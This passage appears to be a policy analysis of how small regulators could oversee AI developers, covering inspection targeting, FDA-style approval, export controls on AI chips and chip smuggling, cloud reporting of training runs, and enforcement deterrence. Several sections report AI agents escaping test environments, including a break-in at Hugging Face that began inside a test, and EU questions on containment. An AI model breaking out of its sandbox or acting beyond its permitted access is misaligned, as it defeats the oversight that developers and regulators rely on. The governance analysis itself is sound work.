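| Recalls and defect reports | Incidents that involve the same safeguard |

With so few firms, an agency would have no useful equivalent to the record of a plant's country or region. It also couldn't fit the weights statistically, as OSHA could from thousands of inspections, so experts would have to set them by judgement and revise them as results came in.

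An agency also has to choose which models to inspect. A new flagship gets attention from journalists, customers and outside testers on the day of its release. An older model with weaker safeguards may have more users, and an unreleased one gets no outside attention. An inspectorate with few hours adds most by inspecting models that nobody else is examining, which is a reason to spend a good part of its time on unreleased models, if the law gives it access.

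AI laws tend to fix when a company must report. New York's developers will file risk assessments every quarter, and developers everywhere know their own release dates. A company could run its misuse filters at full strength while it gathers data for a report and relax them afterwards to save computing power, just as a factory might pollute less on days when regulators monitor the air.

An agency can avoid this with little effort. It can test a released model through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer, and repeat the test on random dates. For internal records, it can pick a random day from the past three months and ask for that day's logs within 72 hours. The company cannot change what it did that day, but it could alter the logs undetected unless it had deposited a digital fingerprint of them at the time. Surprise visits seem less valuable at an AI developer than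 at a drug plant, because there is less to see on the premises and the engineer who can explain a test may be away.

### Which signals should trigger a closer look?

The FDA makes for-cause visits in response to signals from outside the ranking. No AI regulator has a long enough record to show which signals work, so any list for AI developers is partly guesswork. The older cases do suggest several signals.

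Results that look too good can be a sign of falsification. Madoff's reported returns hardly ever dipped, and Markopolos took this as evidence that they were false. At a drug plant in Gujarat in 2013, FDA inspectors found staff running unofficial "trial" tests, a practice that lets a laboratory retest a sample until it passes and then record an official result. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that in at least one case an employee had deleted the raw data. An AI developer could do something similar by running a safety test ten times and reporting only the most reassuring run. An inspector should therefore ask how many times the test was run and check the answer against the records of computing jobs.

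A lack of reported incidents can also be a reason to inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's testing institute all disclosed incidents with autonomous agents in 2026. A developer that uses similar agents just as heavily and reports no incidents may have better controls, or it may be failing to notice them. An agency can find out which by asking to see how the company monitors its agents.

Other signals are easier to interpret. Outside testers' results may differ from the developer's. A company may shorten a test or loosen its pass mark shortly before a release, or announce a large jump in capability with no matching change in its safeguards. A detailed complaint from an employee deserves its own visit, preferably by someone who understands the subject.

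Even mediocre signals help an agency find many more false claims than random selection would. Suppose six developers make 300 checkable claims a year, 15 of them false, and the agency has time to check 60. If it picks all 60 at random, it should expect to find three of the false claims. Now suppose it has signals that flag 80 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones. They would flag about 41 claims, 12 of them false. If every check works, the agency finds all 12 by checking the flagged claims and has time for 19 more checks.

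The agency should use those 19 checks on a random sample of the 259 unflagged claims. They have only about a one-in-five chance of catching any of the three remaining false claims. But a developer that has worked out what triggers a flag will put its false claims among the unflagged ones, where it would run no risk without random checks. With 19 checks, each unflagged claim has about a 7 percent chance of being checked. Deterring the €300 million breach in the earlier example would require a 20 percent chance, which would take 52 random checks. An agency that cannot do that many could make its flags harder to predict. It might publish the factors it considers, so that companies know what to improve, but not how much weight it gives each one.

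## What does an agency gain by controlling a step every firm must pass?

An agency that controls a choke point can make companies come to it, whereas with random checks and warning signals, which help it find false claims, it still has to do the searching. A choke point is a step, supplier or permission that every firm needs and that few parties control. Medicines regulators have one because nobody may sell a new drug without their approval. The American export control bureau has one because a handful of companies make nearly all the chips that train AI models.

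### How three reviewers held back thalidomide

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days.

The Richardson-Merrell company applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. The file went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier as one of seven full-time and four part-time physicians reviewing drugs. She and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found the safety evidence inadequate. The 60-day review period counted only for a complete application, so it restarted each time Kelsey judged the file incomplete and asked for more. She later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.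 The company was still waiting for approval in November 1961, when German doctors linked thalidomide to severe limb defects in newborn babies.

The drug harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken tablets that the company gave to doctors for what it called trials, which the law at the time hardly restricted.

Kelsey succeeded partly because she found a way to keep restarting the review clock. A 1962 law made that unnecessary. Since then, a company has had to show through controlled studies that its drug is effective as well as safe, and wait for the FDA to actively approve it before selling it. The law also gave the agency control over human trials. Today a company must submit its plans for a first trial and wait 30 days. It may then begin unless the FDA stops it, so inaction by the agency blocks sales but not trials.

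An agency that can't require approval before sale has to find a fault, prove it and defend its decision in court while the firm keeps selling. If the firm needs approval first, a shortage of reviewers delays the firm's income, which gives the firm a strong reason to produce good evidence quickly.

Requiring approval also creates a violation that is easy to detect. Inspectors may need months to show that a test result is false, but anyone can notice that a company is selling an unapproved product. If the firm in the worked example had a 95 percent chance of being fined for an unapproved release, the expected cost of a €316 million fine would slightly exceed its €300 million gain. The agency still has to judge whether the evidence in the application is true, and Ranbaxy won approvals with test results it had made up.

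### What the FDA's approval costs

In 2024 the FDA's drug centre had more than 5,000 staff and approved 50 drugs with new active ingredients. That is about 100 staff per new drug, though many work on generic drugs or on the side effects of drugs already on sale. Physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists each review part of an application. The agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting a standard application for a new drug, or within six if the drug could be a major improvement.

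The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year. His critics replied that the number was also falling in countries without such a law. The delays are harder to dispute. In the late 1980s the average review took more than two years, and AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters. Review times fell by about half in the decade after 1992, when company fees began to pay for more reviewers.

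Officials who approve drugs have a reason to be slow. If they approve a harmful drug, Congress may ask who was responsible, but patients who died waiting for a good one are hard to identify. Deadlines encourage faster decisions, but the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later.

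### AI developers mostly do not have to ask

Most AI developers can release a model without anyone's approval. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. California and New York also require reports but not approval. China's rules are the closest to drug approval, because companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. However, much of that assessment concerns political content.

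A review as slow as the FDA's would be too slow for these products. At the pace the British institute measured, the length of the cyber tasks that models can reliably complete would quadruple during a ten-month review, so a model would be well out of date by the time it was approved.

A shorter review might be manageable. Suppose six developers each release four major models a year, and five people spend two months reviewing each model, looking only at its most dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. Those 24 reviews would take 240 person-months, or 20 people working full time. The EU AI Office has 38 people in its safety unit, so it would need more than half of them for these reviews alone. Every major model would also reach the market two months later, and a developer would lose sales while a competitor's model had cleared review and its own had not.

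The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, so requiring approval before release would not have prevented it. The FDA's 30-day rule for trials is a better model for that problem. Before letting agents built on a new model work for days with internet access, a developer could send the agency a plan and begin after, say, ten days unless the agency objects. Such a rule needs fewer staff than full approval because the agency has to act only on the plans that worry it. But an agency without enough staff to read the plans would in effect approve them all.

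### A bureau that works through a few chipmakers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of American goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials abroad, and should be "orders of magnitude larger". A year earlier, it had 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios (2025).

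| | Fiscal year 2024 | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget, whole bureau | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Positions, whole bureau | 585 | About 640, if other units kept their size | 1,077 |
| Budget, enforcement | $86 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions, enforcement | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 (June 2025) | 25 | 65 |

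The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is several times larger than any AI oversight body, but it covers everything from machine tools to drones. In 2025 its enforcement agents averaged 26 cases and 19 leads each. The Government Accountability Office found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needs.

BIS can influence the AI industry with so few people because the supply of chips is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train large models, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. In August 2022 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its two best AI chips to China by sending the company a letter.

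The bureau has three main legal tools:

- An exporter needs a licence to send certain goods to certain countries, and may not ship until it has one. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, in 62 days on average, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. As with a new drug, the applicant has to make its case and wait.
- The Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. It added 142 names in 2025. Sellers have to check their own customers against the list, so they do most of the daily work.
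- The foreign direct product rule extends American control to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on some of these. A version of this rule cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

A choke point lets a small bureau act quickly, but firms can avoid each tool and politicians can reverse the bureau's decisions just as quickly. A company on the Entity List can buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any foreign firm at least half owned by listed parties. Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls* records that the White House announced a one-year suspension of the rule about a month later, after President Trump met President Xi. The export rules for AI chips have also changed repeatedly. In 2025 the administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to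 comply with earlier rules, and lifted the restriction about three months later.

### One export in 10,000

BIS also checks on foreign buyers. Specialists choose which shipments to check, an officer visits the customer to see whether the goods are there and being used as the rules allow, and a supervisor rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The bureau completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after the goods had arrived.

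In fiscal year 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) selected only 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or roughly one in 10,000, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). Most of those exports were presumably harmless, and BIS tries to pick the risky ones. But 23 of the 642 checks it planned there over five years never took place, and managers learned this only from the auditors. In 13 other cases, BIS had not put Chinese parties with a bad or unverified result on its watch list.

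A second report, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), examined the checks related to Russia and Belarus. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, with spreadsheets. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know or use the bureau's guide to choosing targets. The bureau would probably find more diverted goods by spending money on better software and a common method than by spending the same amount on a few extra visits.

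Until recently, BIS also had very few people where AI chips were most likely to go missing. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. Servers smuggled to China through South-East Asia are not recorded as exports to China.

### How many chips got through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Analysts use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a unit of measurement. The middle estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

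Epoch AI, a research group, made the estimate in two ways. It added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, then adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, but they are not fully independent because they share some news reports. The largest uncertainty is what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, but thought anything from 10 to 80 percent was plausible. CNAS (2025), a think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

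Two cases make up nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. In one, prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of its servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at the sites it catalogued, though nobody has shown that the rest went to China. Small operations may be harder to detect, so the true share of the large ones is probably lower. Even so, an agency with 25 officials abroad has good reason to start with the few customers who buy tens of thousands of chips.

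An agency can also find clues without visiting sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares two countries' trade records, much as nuclear inspectors compare two facilities' books. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. One analyst can find this gap with public data, though it isn't proof, because countries sometimes record trade differently.

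Nvidia's position has changed too. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips". Huang maintained that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology or broken export rules. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Nvidia was investigating Megaspeed, which had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, but had found no proof of smuggling. A supplier at a choke point can learn much more about its customers than a bureau can, but it is an awkward choice as the main inspector because it earns money from every sale.

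Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million for exports to Chinese organizations on the Entity List. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty, the highest the law allowed, for Applied Materials, which had exported chipmaking equipment to a company on the list.

The maximum civil fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. A cap that grows with the transaction deters far better than the $1 million caps in state AI laws, but it may still be too low to deter smugglers. By Epoch AI's figures, chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys servers for $100 million would then make $50 million to $100 million before other costs and face a fine of up to $200 million. The fine alone would deter the smuggler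 only if the chance of paying it were above 25 to 50 percent, depending on the resale price. Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which is barely the bottom of that range, and not every case that comes to light ends in a fine. Smugglers also risk up to 20 years in prison, which may worry them more. An established manufacturer can pay a fine and has a business to protect, but a shell company can close before the bureau reaches it.

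### Asking a chip where it is

Several proposals would have the chip help show where it is. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up, so a distant chip cannot appear to be near. The chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or another computer could answer for it.

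The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. Timed signals are only one permitted mechanism. As Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, on-site audits would also qualify. The bill calls for these audits to be "periodic" but doesn't require surprise visits, so a smuggler with enough notice could borrow chips for the day of the count.

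The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

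The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On the day of the hearing, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). His was the last approval congressional leaders needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another of the bills would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

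With location checks, BIS officers would need to visit only those data centres in Malaysia whose chips had stopped responding or responded too slowly. But a chip that stays in Malaysia would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were using it over the internet. Current export rules generally allow this, except for certain prohibited uses and customers. Scott complained about such remote use in his opening statement (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

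### Could cloud providers report the largest training runs?

When a company rents chips from a cloud provider, the provider has a record of it. Banks must already identify their customers and report suspicious payments to help prevent money laundering. Cloud providers could do the same for very large training runs, and the agency would have to deal with only a few dozen providers.

The largest runs would be hard for a provider to miss. With chips like those in the earlier 100,000-chip example, a run at California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, it would cost about $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would cost only a tenth as much, so a provider would have many more customers to consider.

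Providers have a harder time telling what a customer is doing with the chips. In a classic training run, thousands of chips work at a steady, high rate and constantly exchange results. A model that answers users' questions has busier and quieter hours and needs less traffic between chips. But some newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, which looks more like ordinary use. A provider could avoid the problem, without reading customers' data, by reporting every customer above a certain size and leaving the agency to ask what the chips were for.

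A customer that split this run among four providers, or rented under four company names, would need only 8,000 chips per provider or name and would stay below the threshold. Splitting also slows training, because the chips have to exchange results over long distances. An agency could set the reporting level well below the legal threshold and add up the reports itself.

American banks filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in 2023, far more than the roughly 300 staff of the Treasury bureau that receives them could read. An AI agency should receive few reports if cloud companies have to report only their very large customers, since few companies can spend $140 million on one training run. Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have invested in AI developers that rent their chips and might be reluctant to report them, so the agency would need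 to compare their reports with bills and chip purchases.

The United States has tried part of this. In 2023, President Biden issued an order that called for reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a similar requirement to identify customers even if it doesn't want to stop them, because it otherwise cannot know how Chinese companies use American chips.

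### Does computing power still mark the frontier?

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that most AI laws assume companies improve their models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, and that this assumption has begun to fail. While it held, regulators could estimate roughly how capable a model would be from the computing power that went into it. Companies now also gain a great deal from "reasoning" methods, which use computing power in later training or while the model works on an answer, so a threshold that counts only pretraining may miss a very capable model.

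Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two thirds each year, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> two years later, and a company could reach it with 3,600 chips instead of 32,000. The threshold would have applied to the first developer to reach that capability but not to later ones.

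That is a strong argument against using computing power to judge how dangerous a model is, but a weaker one against using it to decide which developers to question. An overseer most needs to hear from the first developer to reach a new capability, because nobody yet knows how the capability behaves. Reasoning methods also need chips, often in large numbers, so control over chips affects a developer however it uses them. An agency could count all the computing power a company uses, or go by its research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The EU already has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

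Cloud reports also miss what some of the largest developers run, because those developers own their data centres. Biden's order covered them by also requiring reports on any computing cluster with a capacity above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or about 100,000 of the same chips. The owner would have to report on itself, but its suppliers could confirm how much computing power it has. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, depends on outside factories to make them. The suppliers would not know what the developer does with the chips, so the agency would still need access to the developer's records.

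Choke points can also drive a rival to build its own supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of processors for Huawei's AI chips a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. The Council on Foreign Relations replies that Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and four million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from 5 to 2 percent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's output would grow faster. The two analyses are largely compatible. SemiAnalysis is counting the processors that factories could make at full capacity, and each processor still needs fast memory, which China also has trouble making, to become a finished AI chip.

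Two percent is more than it sounds, because it is a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A few percent can therefore be enough for one company to work near the frontier. Export controls can limit China to fewer such companies than the United States has, but they are unlikely to prevent it from having any.

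The risk is smaller for an agency that oversees developers in its own country and asks only for information. No company would build a chip factory to avoid reporting information, though it might move some of its training abroad. If the same agency used the choke point to delay models for months, developers would gain much more by getting around it.

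## Do a few enforcement cases change how other firms behave?

AI developers can mostly release a model without anyone's approval, so an agency has to influence them largely by punishing those that break the rules. A small agency can bring only a few serious cases and therefore depends on general deterrence, the effect that punishing one firm has on the conduct of others.

### The enforcement ladder

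In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that a regulator begin with questions and persuasion and use harsher measures only if a firm resists. In their example, the regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence, and finally its loss. They drew these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom.

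Starting with a letter and escalating only when a problem remains unresolved saves a lot of staff time. Suppose an agency finds 100 problems in a year, and a letter takes one day of staff time, a formal demand ten and a contested case 200. If letters settle 80 of the problems and formal demands settle another 15, the agency spends 1,300 days, or about a year's work for six people. Contesting all 100 would take about 90 people.

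Letters work only if firms expect something worse to follow. The agency therefore has to escalate where other firms can see it, and it needs some moderately severe penalties. A regulator that can only write letters or shut a company down will mostly write letters, and the firms it oversees will know that. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted regulators to ease off when a firm starts to cooperate, so that firms gain from cooperating.

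The drawback is that a firm may see little reason to avoid a first breach, since it expects only a letter. That may be tolerable for a late report, but not for carelessness with model weights. An agency can limit the problem by announcing which breaches it will penalise without sending a letter first.

### One press release and 210 inspections

In 2009 OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, began issuing press releases about employers with large penalties. Its regional offices generally did so only for penalties above a cutoff, often $40,000. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are much alike, except that OSHA publicised the penalties above it. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff to compare what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each group.

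After OSHA issued a press release about an employer, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations than those near an employer just below the cutoff for a press release. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

*Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and reports a similar effect for fines. In the year after a state's regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two thirds. The mills that weren't fined improved almost as much as the one that was. Warnings and other sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect, which suggests that milder sanctions do little to deter other firms.

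Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. Firms don't know how strict the regulator is, so they judge that from its actions. Suppose a developer thinks a new agency is equally likely to be strict, fining 30 percent of serious breaches, or lenient, fining 2 percent. The developer can use Bayes' rule to update this estimate after seeing how the agency treats other firms.

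| What the developer has seen | Chance that the agency is strict | Expected chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 16% |
| One breach that led to a fine | 94% | 28% |
| One breach that led to nothing | 42% | 14% |
| Three breaches that led to nothing | 27% | 9% |

In the earlier worked example, a €1.5 billion fine deterred a breach only if the firm thought it had more than a 20 percent chance of having to pay it. Here, a single fine is enough to raise the firm's estimate above 20 percent. One case would change firms' estimates much less if the regulator had a long record, so a new agency's first cases matter most.

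The figure of 210 inspections won't apply to AI. A press release about one workplace can reach many others, but a case against one of six developers can influence only the other five, although they would follow it closely. The mills and workplaces also had fairly clear rules to follow, whereas a developer that reads about a competitor's fine for an inadequate risk assessment may not know what to change.

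### Twenty prosecutors and the bribery law

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 bars companies with certain ties to the United States from bribing foreign officials. For decades the government rarely enforced it. By the law firm Gibson Dunn's count, the Justice Department and the SEC brought five cases under the act in 2004 and 74 in 2010. The Justice Department's specialised unit was small throughout, with about 20 prosecutors until the department decided in 2015 to add ten.

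The unit avoided most of the work by settling cases. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but drop them after a few years if the company pays, cooperates and improves its controls. Companies accept because they could lose government contracts if convicted. They also hire law firms to investigate their conduct and give prosecutors the results. Siemens, which agreed to pay American authorities $800 million in 2008, had its lawyers and accountants spend about 1.5 million hours on its investigation, the equivalent of 20 prosecutors working 1,500 hours a year for 50 years.

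Settlements also widened the law's reach. Prosecutors claimed authority over foreign companies on grounds such as payments routed through American banks, and most companies paid without challenging the claim in court. Other firms studied the published agreements to learn what prosecutors expected of a compliance programme. Economists Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter found indirect evidence that conduct changed. After enforcement increased, night-time light, a rough measure of economic activity, grew in African communities near mines and oil fields whose owners were subject to the law.

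The government did less well when defendants fought Foreign Corrupt Practices Act charges in court. In 2012 the Justice Department abandoned a case against 22 people it had charged after a sting, because two trials had produced no convictions. In 2018 an appeals court restricted the law's use against foreigners who did not work for an American company. Deterrence also depends on politics. President Trump paused enforcement in February 2025, and the Justice Department resumed it four months later under narrower guidelines.

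An AI agency could copy the practice of making a company pay for its own investigation, provided someone independent checks the result. The agency would have to offer the company something in return. The Justice Department could offer to drop a prosecution, but few AI regulators can threaten one.

### Companies that paid and companies that fought

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The FTC generally could not fine a company for a first offence of this kind, so Facebook paid nothing, but it agreed to 20 years of outside privacy assessments. In March 2018 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating the company again, after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users.

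In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a privacy case with the FTC, which had about 40 staff working on privacy. The fine was then by far the largest privacy penalty in the world, at around 9 percent of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the share that the EU AI Act allows. Facebook's shares still rose on the day newspapers reported that the FTC had approved the settlement. The company had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise mostly reflects relief that the case was ending. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had broken the order from this settlement too, and Meta challenged the agency in court.

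The FTC is now investigating AI developers as well. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had a harder task because it is the main EU privacy regulator for Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok. Under the EU's 2018 privacy law, a company answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for all four is Ireland. The commission had about 110 staff in early 2019. It proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but other European regulators objected, and the final fine in September 2021 was €225 million. WhatsApp was still contesting the decision more than three years later.

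By the end of 2024 the authority had imposed fines of about €3.5 billion and collected less than 1 percent of that, because a company does not have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine. A large company can therefore delay payment for years while paying only legal fees, and its competitors can see that.

The same authority did much better when it sought a court order. In August 2024 it asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train its AI model, Grok. Within days X agreed to suspend the practice, and in September it made the commitment permanent. The authority got this change without a fine or a long legal dispute.

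### The EU AI Office's first four months

For a year before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office could only try to persuade providers to comply. Providers already had duties under the AI Act, and the office held technical compliance dialogues with them, according to the European Commission. But in March 2026 an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones had hesitated to share information, including a mandatory summary of their training data (Bertuzzi 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

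Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Some later accounts give 1 September, the day Boursorama published *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives that date for the requests. The August date is more likely, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

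Reports that the office questioned more than 30 companies about safety run two groups together. The office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. They had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It put its questions on security and safety to some developers of the most advanced models:

- How do they protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by an AI?
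- How much access do they give outside evaluators, and what do they do with outside safety recommendations?
- How do they monitor the use of a model after its release?

Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers had received no request because the office had been in close dialogue with them for months. This is consistent with the ladder, in which companies that cooperate get fewer formal demands. The Commission has promised similar treatment to companies that signed the code of practice, and Christoph argues that making the difference in treatment visible would give others a reason to sign.

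The document was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company can be fined for answering a simple request misleadingly, but not for ignoring it. If the company doesn't respond, the Commission can issue a binding demand with penalties. Euractiv describes much the same sequence for the AI Act, in which a company risks a fine for silence only after a second request. Each request must include a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

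In the autumn, the office turned to the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The news agency dpa-AFX had reported the requests by 9 October (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). That day, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, the office's independent advisers, that the first requests had also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

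The office asked the two companies about the incidents, the changes made since and the difficulty of monitoring new models. The Scientific Panel warned Virkkunen that leading developers' security and safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might be going unreported.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Within four months of gaining its powers, the office had moved from voluntary documents to formal questions and begun to consider the next step. That is quick for the Commission, though Uuk notes that critics in Brussels had already complained by early October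 about the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

### Does the AI Act cover an escape from a test?

The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a disputed reading of the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such work. In his view, an agent that escapes during development has not been "put into service" in any ordinary sense.

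An unnamed Commission official said the office would not police the testing phase. But the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The text of the Act partly supports each side. It excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an agent that breaks into a working platform is certainly acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these escapes were accidents. The virus comparison explains why the EU would want authority over an escape, but a judge will look for a provision in the Act that grants it.

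People familiar with the matter described a narrower argument to Bloomberg. The breach would be a failure to assess risk properly during internal research, and the escape would be evidence of that failure. The Act gives this argument some support, because the duty to notify the Commission of an advanced model can begin before release. It is less clear when the duty to assess and reduce risk begins. If it begins only when a model goes on sale, Scannell's objection still applies.

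Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. That notification may have weakened OpenAI's position, but a company can report an incident as a precaution without accepting that the law required it.

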